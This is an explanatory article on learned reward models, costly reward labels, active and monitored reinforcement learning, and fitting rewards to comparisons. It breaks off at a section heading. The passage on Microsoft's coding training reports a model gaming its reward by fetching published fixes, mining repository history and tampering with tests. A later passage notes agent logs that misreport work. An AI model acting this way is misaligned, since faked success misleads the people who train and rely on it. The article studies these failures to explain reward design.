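# Learned reward models and reward estimation when the true reward is costly to observe

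## What a reward is and why it can be costly to observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the result. Training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Games have a built-in reward because the rules determine who won, but most useful work does not. Someone has to examine a software repair or a legal memo to judge its quality, which takes time and money, and sometimes knowledge that nobody has.

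When a reward is costly to observe, researchers usually estimate it. They collect a limited number of judgements, fit a function called a reward model to predict the judgement for outcomes nobody has examined, and train the agent on the predictions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a coding assistant, built on a language model, receives a software repository and a bug report and has to produce a patch, a set of edits that fixes the bug. At every step the assistant is in some state, which consists of the current files and everything it has read so far. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. It chooses actions according to its policy, which here is the language model itself and gives each possible action a probability. Rewards may arrive after any action. The return is the total reward over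 the whole attempt, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If the assistant receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.81. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

For language models, many methods treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, so the return is just one reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

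Now suppose that only an end-to-end test can fully check a patch. Engineers install the entire product, run a day of realistic traffic through it and look at what broke, which costs $500. The result is the patch's true reward, the score it deserves by the designer's intentions, whether or not anyone pays to see it. Scoring 100,000 patches this way would cost $50 million, so the designer uses a proxy reward, a cheaper substitute for the true one. It could come from unit tests that each check one function in a second, a colleague's quick look, or a reward model's prediction. A label is one piece of purchased feedback, and its price is the query cost. A verifier is any procedure that checks correctness, whether cheap or costly.

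Theorists have started to include the cost of observing rewards in their models. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) studies a learner that does not know the reward function and can query a noisy source of rewards only a limited number of times. These queries are the main cost when a person or a verifier has to answer them.

### Four kinds of cost

Most of the $500 pays for expert time. This is the most tractable cost because more time can be bought, but the time needed grows with the size of the work being judged. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels, which someone has to read before the agent can be rewarded. An AI judge, a language model asked to score or compare outcomes, is cheaper than a human reader but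 still costs money. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, names computing such scores as a main bottleneck.

Delay differs from other obstacles to observing a reward because spending more money rarely shortens it. Leike and colleagues give the example of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to appear. A slow memory leak in a coding assistant's patch also takes time to show up. By the time the label arrives, the policy has changed, and the label describes a kind of patch the assistant no longer writes.

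Trying an action to observe its reward can also cause harm. In a simulator, the agent can restart after even the worst outcome. Outside one, it may send an email that no assistant should ever send, or cook with a poisonous ingredient (both examples come from Leike and colleagues). The worst outcomes are therefore the most harmful to observe. The agent has to learn that they are bad without experiencing them, so the reward model must be right about outcomes for which it has no data.

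Finally, some outcomes are impossible for people to assess without help. The 2018 agenda gives x86 machine code, a folded protein and the internal activations of a neural network as examples. It proposes recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people judge harder ones.

### Why writing the reward by hand fails

A designer could instead write the reward as a program. For some tasks, it is hard to know how to start. A reward for scrambling an egg, for example, would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Software repair looks far more promising, so it is a better test of this approach.

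*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes how the team built 265,617 automatically gradable tasks from an initial pool of 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. A patch earns credit if it fixes the same failing tests as the original human fix and breaks none that passed before. The model does not see these tests while it works. The team also confirmed for every task that an empty patch fails and the human fix succeeds.

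The model under training still found ways to score without repairing anything. It searched the internet for the published fix, retrieved the fix from later changes recorded in the repository's history, and tampered with the tests. The team cut network access, erased the later history and restored the test files before grading, but it concedes that some exploits remain hard to prevent, such as altering the testing framework while it runs. Each exploit relies on a gap between the condition the designers wrote, that the tests pass, and their intended goal, that the assistant repair the bug. To write the reward correctly, they would have had to foresee every such gap.

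Hand-written rewards are still useful. A program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable by program wherever possible. But the range of such tasks is limited. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, one answer has many equivalent written forms, and a rule that checks a whole proof is hard to design. There is mostly no rule that can score how helpful an explanation is.

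### The reward-modelling loop

The standard alternative took its modern form in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the true reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward that the reward model predicted.
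2. The system picked pairs of clips of this behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a person said which was better. Such a judgement is a comparison.
3. The reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far, and its new predictions went back to the policy.

A reward model saves human time because it can be reused. A person answers each question once, in three to five seconds, and the model then scores every later step with little computation. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to what they achieved with the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

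Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents improved on most games, but they never learned to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, they did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which the score does not reward.

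For language models, the loop usually starts after the model has been trained to imitate human-written answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the policy using the reward model's scores. Comparisons are useful because, as Liu and colleagues observe, judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In the coding example, the designer might buy 500 end-to-end tests for $250,000, fit a reward model to the results, and use it to score the other 99,500 patches.

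Collecting more feedback during training matters because the policy changes and produces behaviour unlike anything in the early labelled data, and because agents learn to exploit a reward model that is not updated.

### Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it

Leike and colleagues generalized this loop. They proposed learning "what to achieve" from people and leaving "how to achieve it" to reinforcement learning. Users then only have to judge outcomes, and the learning algorithm works out which of a thousand keystrokes mattered. If users had to demonstrate the task instead, they would need to know how to do it, and an agent that copied them would rarely do much better than they did. Separating the two also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the assistant writes bad patches, engineers can check separately whether the reward model scores them wrongly or the policy has failed to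 find the ones it scores well. They can also switch to a stronger agent later without collecting all the feedback again.

In principle, a suitable reward function exists if there is at least one history in which the agent behaves as intended, because a function that rewards only such histories is suitable. This does not guarantee that anyone can learn the function from a practical number of labels, so the proposal rests on two assumptions.

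One assumption behind reward modeling is that a learner can capture the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most humans manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning handles concepts nobody can define well, such as the difference between a picture of a cat and one of a dog. The backflip learned from human feedback is weak evidence for this assumption. But a reward model can do well on average and still be badly wrong about something that matters. When Microsoft AI audited its reward model, trained entirely on human preferences, 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy still received at least 3 points out of 5. The company uses a separate judge to check compliance instead of relying on that score, and a response that fails gets the minimum reward whatever its other qualities.

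The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The supporting analogy comes from complexity theory, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking the answer is as hard as giving it. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is easier to check. This helps only if the user can tell when an explanation is wrong.

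The analogy also has a gap. Checking a trip is easy, but nobody knows a quick way to check that *no* trip exists, and "this patch opens no security hole" is the same kind of claim. The 2018 agenda used research as an example in favour of the assumption, since peer reviewers routinely judge papers they could not have written. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes the training of research and coding agents as a setting where the reward is harder to verify than the task. For instance, if the log of an agent's work misreports what the agent did, a reward computed from it can credit experiments that never ran. The assumption covers only "many tasks", and for many it plainly holds, but it looks weakest for long tasks in which the agent supplies the evidence about its own work.

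### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A reward model learns from the answers of one policy and then scores those of another. Designers therefore keep track of how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and the common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀ answering the same prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

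where the sum runs over all answers y and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the policies agree. If the starting policy proposed a one-line fix 10% of the time and a longer rewrite otherwise, and the trained policy splits evenly between them, the divergence is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51.

Many training methods subtract τ times this quantity from the expected reward as a penalty. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With τ = 1, scoring one point more than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so small errors in the reward model cause large changes in behaviour.

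There is also a way to use a reward model with no further training. Best-of-N means sampling N answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Its divergence from the original policy follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single random answer u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the answer's probability. Averaging its logarithm over the selected answers gives log N + (N−1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N, so

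KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

At N = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. At N = 256 it gives only 4.55, so the policy moves slowly as N grows. The formula is exact when no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise.

KL divergence does not account for the quality of the scorer. Suppose 30% of the assistant's patches would pass the end-to-end test. Best-of-16 delivers a working patch 99.7% of the time with a perfect scorer, but only 30% of the time with a scorer whose ranking is unrelated to correctness. The divergence can be 1.84 in both cases, because it measures how strongly the designer has optimised the proxy, not whether the true reward rose. With enough optimisation, the true reward can fall while the proxy keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

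### Learned rewards, judges and checks in 2026

The 2018 agenda predates the large language models that now use its ideas, and developers no longer rely only on a single reward model trained on human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares training on human feedback, on verifiable rewards such as a known answer in mathematics, and on rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. Developers mostly mix the three. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a clean split between learned and checkable rewards as useful for teaching but rare in practice.

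Automatic checks are the first choice where they exist, but even these often include a learned model. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses fixed rules for code and logic but a learned verifier for science and mathematics. This verifier beat a standard rule-based answer checker by 2.0% on average.

Developers differ more over how to handle the rest. Microsoft AI kept a reward model trained on human preferences and added AI judges, which it can redirect without waiting for new human data. *GLM-5* (2026) also describes using both, on the grounds that judges are harder to exploit than reward models but give noisier scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. Instead, the model being trained judges answers against rubrics, with a small set of human annotations.

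In the June 2026 Interconnects conversation *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning, at least in the recipes that companies disclose. Timbers, a former colleague at the research institute Ai2, suspected that the shift is partly due to fashion. He pointed out that NVIDIA kept a traditional human-feedback stage for its Nemotron 3 Super model and reported large gains from it.

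The KL penalty is now less common, as is the older recipe. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, lists several developers who dropped it when training on verifiable rewards. He broadly accepts the usual reason, which is that a checkable reward is the true reward rather than a proxy, so there is nothing to overoptimise. The repository histories and tampered tests at Microsoft AI suggest that this overstates how reliable the checks are, since a passing test is strong evidence of a repaired bug but is still a proxy.

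## Deciding when to pay to see a reward

In the coding example, the designer bought 500 end-to-end tests and left the other patches to a reward model. Whether 500 was the right number depends on the value of the results, which are useful only if they change what the assistant does next. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) makes this choice part of the learning problem. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward for a fixed query cost c. It tries to maximise total reward minus total query costs. Rewards it never sees still count in full, because a broken patch does damage even if nobody tests it.

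### The price of a label in a bandit problem

The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit. There is only one state, and the agent chooses repeatedly among K actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean. Suppose the coding assistant can repair bugs with strategy A or strategy B, and a working patch earns a reward of 1. Let μ* be the mean reward of the best arm, R_t the reward in round t, and Q_t equal to 1 if the agent pays in that round and 0 otherwise. Over n rounds, the regret is

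Regretₙ = E[Σ (μ* − R_t + cQ_t)],

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n. It measures the loss relative to someone who knew the best arm from the start and never paid for a label. Say A repairs 70% of bugs, B repairs 50%, and a test costs as much as two working patches. An agent that tests 50 patches from each strategy and then uses A forever has a regret of 210. Only 10 of that comes from using B, and the other 200 is the testing bill.

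When labels are free, regret must grow about as fast as n^(1/2), where n is the number of trials. The hard case is a pair of arms whose means differ by a small gap Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² labels, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Each of these trials loses at most Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. An agent that picks an arm blindly instead risks losing nΔ. The two losses are equal when Δ = 1/√n, where both are about n^(1/2).

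With a query cost, each label costs c however similar the arms are, so distinguishing two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ costs about c/Δ². Setting this equal to nΔ, the regret from playing the worse arm for all n rounds, gives Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and a regret of about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds and c = 1, this is about 464, compared with 100 without a query cost, ignoring constants. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case.

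Krueger and colleagues had already derived the 2/3 exponent from partial monitoring, the theory of decisions in which feedback may not reveal the payoff. Playing an arm and paying to see its reward counts as one action, and playing it without paying counts as another, which gives no feedback. The theory sorts problems with two outcomes into four classes by worst-case regret: trivial (zero), easy (n^(1/2)), hard (n^(2/3)) and hopeless (n). Ordinary bandit problems are easy, but charging to see rewards makes them hard. Letting the learner buy results for arms it did not play does not bring regret back to n^(1/2), as *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) describes.

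These rates are for the worst-case gap at each n. If the gap is fixed and not small, far fewer labels are enough. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents an algorithm that pays to see the reward in only about log n rounds. But when the gap Δ is small, observation is still expensive. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) points out that the total observation cost grows as 1/Δ², while ordinary regret grows as 1/Δ, so halving the gap quadruples the observation cost.

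### Why the usual exploration rules never pay

The popular exploration methods in reinforcement learning, optimism and Thompson sampling, never buy a reward label. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of anything it knows little about, then acts as if the bonus were real. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the world at random from its beliefs and acts optimally in that version. Both agents therefore plan as if they knew the rewards, and under that assumption a label costs c and provides no useful information.

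Random exploration does not help much either. Schulze and Evans (2018) note in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that taking an action and paying to see its reward always earns c less than taking the same action without paying. An agent that learns the value of each option by trial and error will therefore learn to stop paying, even when it needs to see more rewards.

A more careful agent could calculate how much the next label would improve its decision, but this can make it stop too early. Suppose 21 of 30 tested patches from A worked and 15 of 30 from B did. No single further result can put B ahead, so the agent values the next label at zero and stops, even though twenty more results might well have changed its choice. This happens because the calculation considers only the next label, whose value often depends on the labels that follow it.

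When rewards are 0 or 1, the agent can find an exact solution by working backwards through every state of knowledge it might reach. But the number of these states grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds, so two arms and 10,000 rounds give around 10¹⁶ states.

### Pay first, then stop

The best plan is to pay for labels during an initial stretch and then never pay again. If the agent declines to pay in some round, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use what a label would teach it, so a label that wasn't worth paying for before still isn't.

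*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves this intuition. Given any policy that mixes paid and unpaid rounds, the proof constructs a new policy that simulates the original and carries out all of its paid rounds first, in the same order. The unpaid rounds revealed nothing, so moving them to the end does not change what the policy learns. The new policy then picks one of the original's unpaid actions at random and repeats it for the remaining rounds. Its expected regret is no higher than the original's.

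The proof assumes that the reward distribution stays fixed. Language-model training does not fully satisfy this assumption, which is one reason the reward-modelling loop keeps collecting labels as the policy changes.

What remains is to decide when to stop. Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic, which compares the price of changing the agent's mind with the loss from being wrong. For two arms, the estimated number of labels needed to bring the weaker arm level with the leader is

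m = 2((T + 1)Δ̂)²,

rounded up, where T is the number of labels already bought for the weaker arm and Δ̂ is the estimated gap. The square appears because an average drifts like a random walk, which needs about four times as many steps to go twice as far. The agent pays if cm < αL. Here L is the expected loss from committing to the leader for all remaining rounds, and α is a tuning constant, set to 1 below.

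Suppose 10,000 bugs need fixing and a working patch is worth $250, so a $500 test has a query cost of 2. The agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. It tests 10 patches from each strategy, and 7 from A and 5 from B work. Its estimates are now 8/12 and 6/12, a gap of 0.167, which gives m = 7 and a price of 14 working patches. Because B might still be better, committing to A would lose about 0.02 working patches per bug on average over the agent's beliefs, or roughly 200 over the remaining 9,980 bugs. The agent keeps testing because 14 is far below 200.

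After 30 tests of each strategy, with 21 and 15 successes, the gap is 0.188 and m has risen to 68, at a price of 136. The expected loss from committing to A has fallen to roughly 30, so the agent stops testing and uses A for everything that remains. It has spent at most $30,000, while testing every patch would have cost $5 million.

In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic did not quite beat the best competing method at either cost, but it was more robust across costs. Tucker and colleagues later compared it with their own rule, which keeps querying as long as one more label lowers an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than the query cost c. Neither method did best in every setting, but on two-armed problems the heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. Committing to the wrong arm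 did little harm when the gap between the arms was small or the horizon was short, and more harm otherwise.

Tucker and colleagues' rule also works when the situation changes from round to round. The argument for stopping permanently then fails, because a label that is worthless for one user may be informative for the next. In a test on records of articles shown on Yahoo's front page, the rule did as well as a regression model that had free access to all the data.

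Labels can also differ in cost. Checking a short factual answer takes little time, while checking a legal argument can take an expert hours. Schur and colleagues show that when similar actions have similar rewards, an agent can avoid some expensive labels by buying cheaper ones for similar actions and inferring the rest. In their simulations, the regret of one such algorithm hardly changed as the most expensive label's cost rose, while the regret of older methods increased. The older methods had no way to prefer cheaper labels, so the comparison is mainly evidence for the value of considering cost at all.

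### Value of information when actions have consequences

In longer tasks, an action also determines which states the agent can reach next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In these tasks, a label can be useless even if the agent knows nothing about the reward it would reveal.

Every repair attempt, for instance, begins with reading the bug report. The assistant cannot skip that step, so paying to score it cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment around this idea called long-Y, a corridor that forks only at its far end. The agent always passes through the corridor, so only the two states beyond the fork are worth querying.

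The value of information makes this precise. For the reward of a particular state and action, it is

VOI = E[V(π_informed) − V(π_ignorant)],

where V is the expected return of a policy, the informed agent knows that reward and the ignorant one does not. The average runs over the environments that the agent considers possible. Krueger and colleagues then set the number of times to query that reward to N = k × (episodes remaining) × VOI / c, where k controls how eager the agent is to pay.

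Suppose an agent's beliefs about the rewards at the two ends of the fork are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without more information, it expects 0 from either end. If it knew the reward at one end, it would go there when that reward was positive and to the other end otherwise, earning 0.4 on average. With 4,096 episodes left, c = 10 and k = 1, the formula gives a limit of about 163 queries for that end and zero for every state in the corridor.

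But 163 observations is a lot, since ten already estimate the mean to within about 0.3 if single observations have a standard deviation of 1. The formula uses the value of knowing the reward perfectly and ignores how much of that value the first few labels provide. The experiments also show a tendency to buy too many labels. In a ten-state chain with reward only at the end, agents using VOI collected more reward than their competitors but paid for so many labels that they did worse overall. Never paying did remarkably well in the chain when queries were expensive. VOI agents did best in long-Y, where they avoided the corridor. Krueger and colleagues do not regard these small tests as a rigorous comparison.

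Labels for recorded data can also be valued by their effect on the policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a fixed budget instead of a price and studies which states in a dataset to label so that the resulting policy earns the highest return. Choosing which answers to show people for comparison is a similar problem.

Schulze and Evans tried to calculate the long-term value of labels more accurately by simulating possible futures. Their algorithm, BAMCP++, samples environments consistent with the agent's beliefs and builds a tree of what might happen after each choice, including the choice to pay. An earlier version, BAMCP, almost never paid, because its simulated agent ignored the labels it paid for. It might see one arm succeed ten times out of ten and still pick the other arm just as often. In BAMCP++, the simulated agent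 learns from its simulated labels, so the algorithm can account for the benefit of paying.

BAMCP++ worked well on small problems. With two arms that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5, it came close to the best possible return once there were more than about 15 rounds. On 25 random environments with five states and three actions, it averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each state-action pair the first N times it is visited, and 48.5 for the mind-changing cost heuristic.

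The ranking reversed on longer tasks. In a ten-state environment that forks at the start and runs for 50 episodes, BAMCP++ scored 32.9 and the first-N rule scored 42.9. BAMCP++ still ran the same number of simulations, although there were far more possible futures. The first-N rule also benefited because all rewards were about equally noisy, so one value of N suited them all. Even so, exact reasoning about the value of labels is hard to scale, and a crude rule can do better than a poor approximation of it.

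### When visibility depends on the agent's surroundings

An agent in active reinforcement learning can see any reward by paying for it. Outside this model, whether a reward is visible often depends on circumstances. For example, a human supervisor may go home in the evening, or a sensor may cover only half a room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases, usually called Mon-MDP.

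A Mon-MDP adds a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states, such as on and off, and its own actions and rewards, such as a negative reward for each step it is on. It shows the agent either the true environment reward or a blank. The agent's return is the sum of environment and monitor rewards, including environment rewards it did not see. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent has an action that requests the reward and incurs an immediate penalty. In general, the agent may have to do several things, such as walk to a switch, before it can see the reward.

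Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a simple corridor to show why it is difficult to decide when to observe a reward. A small coin lies at the left end and a large coin at the right end, and the agent starts one step from the small coin. It can see a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to discover this.

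Suppose the agent starts with the optimistic belief that each coin is worth 10. Pushing the button looks like a pure loss, and with discounting the left coin looks better than the right one because it is closer. The agent takes the left coin without pushing the button and sees a blank. In an ordinary environment, it would discover that the coin is worth much less than 10 and go elsewhere. Here nothing contradicts its belief, so it keeps taking the left coin forever. Giving the agent visible penalties for every step away from the large coin does not help, because the small coin still appears to end those penalties sooner.

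Parisi and colleagues address this by not using estimated rewards to guide exploration. Their agent periodically picks the combination of state and action it has tried least often and travels there. It learns the route from whether it has arrived, a signal that is always visible. These trips become rarer over time, and between them the agent takes whatever action currently looks best.

This was tested in several small environments with five kinds of monitor, including one that hid non-zero rewards half the time at random and one that required a correct sequence of costly actions. The proposed agent was the only one that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all these settings. Even the random monitor made a purely optimistic agent settle on bad policies.

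### Rewards that can never be seen

This method's guarantee requires every reward to be visible under some condition. If a reward is never visible, the agent may be unable to tell which policy is best, however long it explores. Researchers call a Mon-MDP unsolvable when no single policy is optimal for every reward function consistent with what the agent could observe. If the agent can never see any reward, any policy could be optimal, and the problem is hopeless.

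*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a worst-case standard for these problems. The agent cannot rule out that every reward it can never see takes the lowest possible value, and a policy is minimax-optimal if it is optimal in that case. In the paper's example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal choice is gold. In a solvable problem the agent needs no such assumption, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

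Monitored MBIE-EB builds on a standard method that estimates how the environment works and adds a bonus to uncertain quantities. The bonus shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations. The new algorithm keeps separate bonuses for the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the way states change. For environment rewards, N counts only the visits on which the agent saw the reward.

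On its own, this would keep sending the agent back to rewards it can never see, because their bonuses would never shrink. The algorithm therefore gives the lowest possible value to every reward the agent has not yet seen. Once the agent has seen a reward, the algorithm uses the ordinary estimate and bonus for it.

That creates the opposite problem, because an agent that assumes the worst about an unseen reward has no reason to look for it. So the algorithm sets aside some episodes only for exploration, in which the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states where it might see something new. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, the algorithm uses 1 − e^(−β/n) as an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed, where β sets the degree of caution. With β = 3, this estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent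 gradually stops trying to see rewards that never appear. In practice, the number of exploration episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, γ is the discount factor, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. A matching argument for bandits shows that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is useless as a forecast, however. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵ alone is ten billion.

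On 48 benchmark tasks, Monitored MBIE-EB beat Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 and matched it on the other five. In these tasks, which come from the earlier collection, the agent has some way to see every reward, so the results are evidence of faster exploration but provide little evidence about pessimism. The evidence for pessimism comes mainly from Bottleneck, a gridworld with cells whose rewards are never visible. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The older agent kept entering them because it started with random guesses about their value and had no observations to correct those guesses. Giving the new algorithm a description of how the monitor worked in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30% on average.

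Bottleneck is a favourable test for pessimism, though, because its hidden cells do carry the lowest possible reward, −10. Kazemipour and colleagues also acknowledge that the older method would eventually find the right policy in such problems if it started from pessimistic guesses.

### What pessimism costs, and what generalisation adds

A pessimistic agent gives up every good outcome that it cannot verify. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10, and the agent has good reason to be 95% sure that the treasure is on the left. Going left is worth 0.45 on average, more than four times as much as the gold. A minimax agent still takes the gold, because it considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. That may be sensible for an assistant that could delete a database, but in many ordinary tasks it would rule out most useful behaviour.

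The algorithms described so far also learn each state's reward separately. A person who has watered the plants in the left half of a room can water similar plants in the right half without anyone's approval. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests whether a neural reward model can generalize in the same way. A simulated robot looks after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. Even this simple world has more than 10¹⁸ states, far too many to learn about one at a time.

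In one experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot can't observe anything that rules out watering being harmful on the right. But the reward model applied what it had learned on the left to the right, and the robot did about equally well in both halves. A designer who uses 500 tested patches to score 99,500 untested ones also assumes that the unseen rewards follow the same pattern as the seen ones.

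Generalizing from observed rewards to unobserved ones can fail. Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point for watering one but never saw the penalty. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The cacti looked different in its input, but nothing in the training data indicated that the difference mattered.

To address this, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The models should mostly agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar plants. Training repeatedly draws ten of the models and improves the policy according to the most pessimistic one. The resulting policy watered familiar plants in the unmonitored half slightly more often than the policy trained on a single reward model. It gave about a fifth as much water to one type of new plant,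 which the original policy had watered about four times per episode.

This pessimism is more selective than assuming the worst about everything unseen, and it keeps most of the benefit of generalisation. But it works only when the models disagree. If all 500 had wrongly predicted that a new plant needed water, the robot would have watered it. The experiment measured how often the robot watered new plants, not whether they needed water, so it shows that the policy became more cautious but not whether the caution improved its decisions.

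## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The plant-watering robot learned from numerical rewards. People can give numbers too, but Christiano and colleagues asked them only which of two clips was better, because they found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. A reviewer might give a patch 7 out of 10 on Monday and a similar one 5 on Friday, and a stricter colleague might never go above 6. Neither problem arises when each reviewer just picks the better of two patches.

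Comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores are perfect. On simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues fitted some reward models to each clip's exact total reward and others only to which clip in a pair had the higher total. The comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where clipping left little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

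However, a comparison carries no information about absolute quality. If both patches crash, one still wins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to choose a score above which an answer is acceptable. Some developers therefore collect scores as well. *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses the difference between two answers' scores as a margin, so the reward model has to put a larger gap between their rewards when one answer is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (2025) also trains on the strength of preferences.

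Demonstrations are still useful for giving the policy a reasonable start. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's first policy on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and its reward model on 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

### From choices to a likelihood

To learn from comparisons, a designer needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Suppose two answers to a prompt x, y₁ and y₂, have true rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂). A randomly chosen person perceives each reward with some error and picks the answer that looks better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that if the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, then

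P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank sports teams, converts the difference between two options' rewards into the probability that the option with the higher reward wins the comparison. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

If people's choices are independent, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of these terms, one for each comparison. The best-fitting reward function maximises that product. It is easier to work with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and gives the logistic loss:

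loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the winner of each comparison and y⁻ the loser.

Suppose the reward model gives patch A a reward of 2 and patch B a reward of 1. It then predicts that a reviewer will prefer A with probability σ(2 − 1), or 0.73. If the reviewer does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. The gradient with respect to the gap between the rewards has size 1 − 0.73, or 0.27, and training raises A's reward and lowers B's. If the reviewer prefers B, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient has size 0.73 in the opposite direction, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one.

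Adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing in this calculation, because the likelihood depends only on differences.

### Building and training the network

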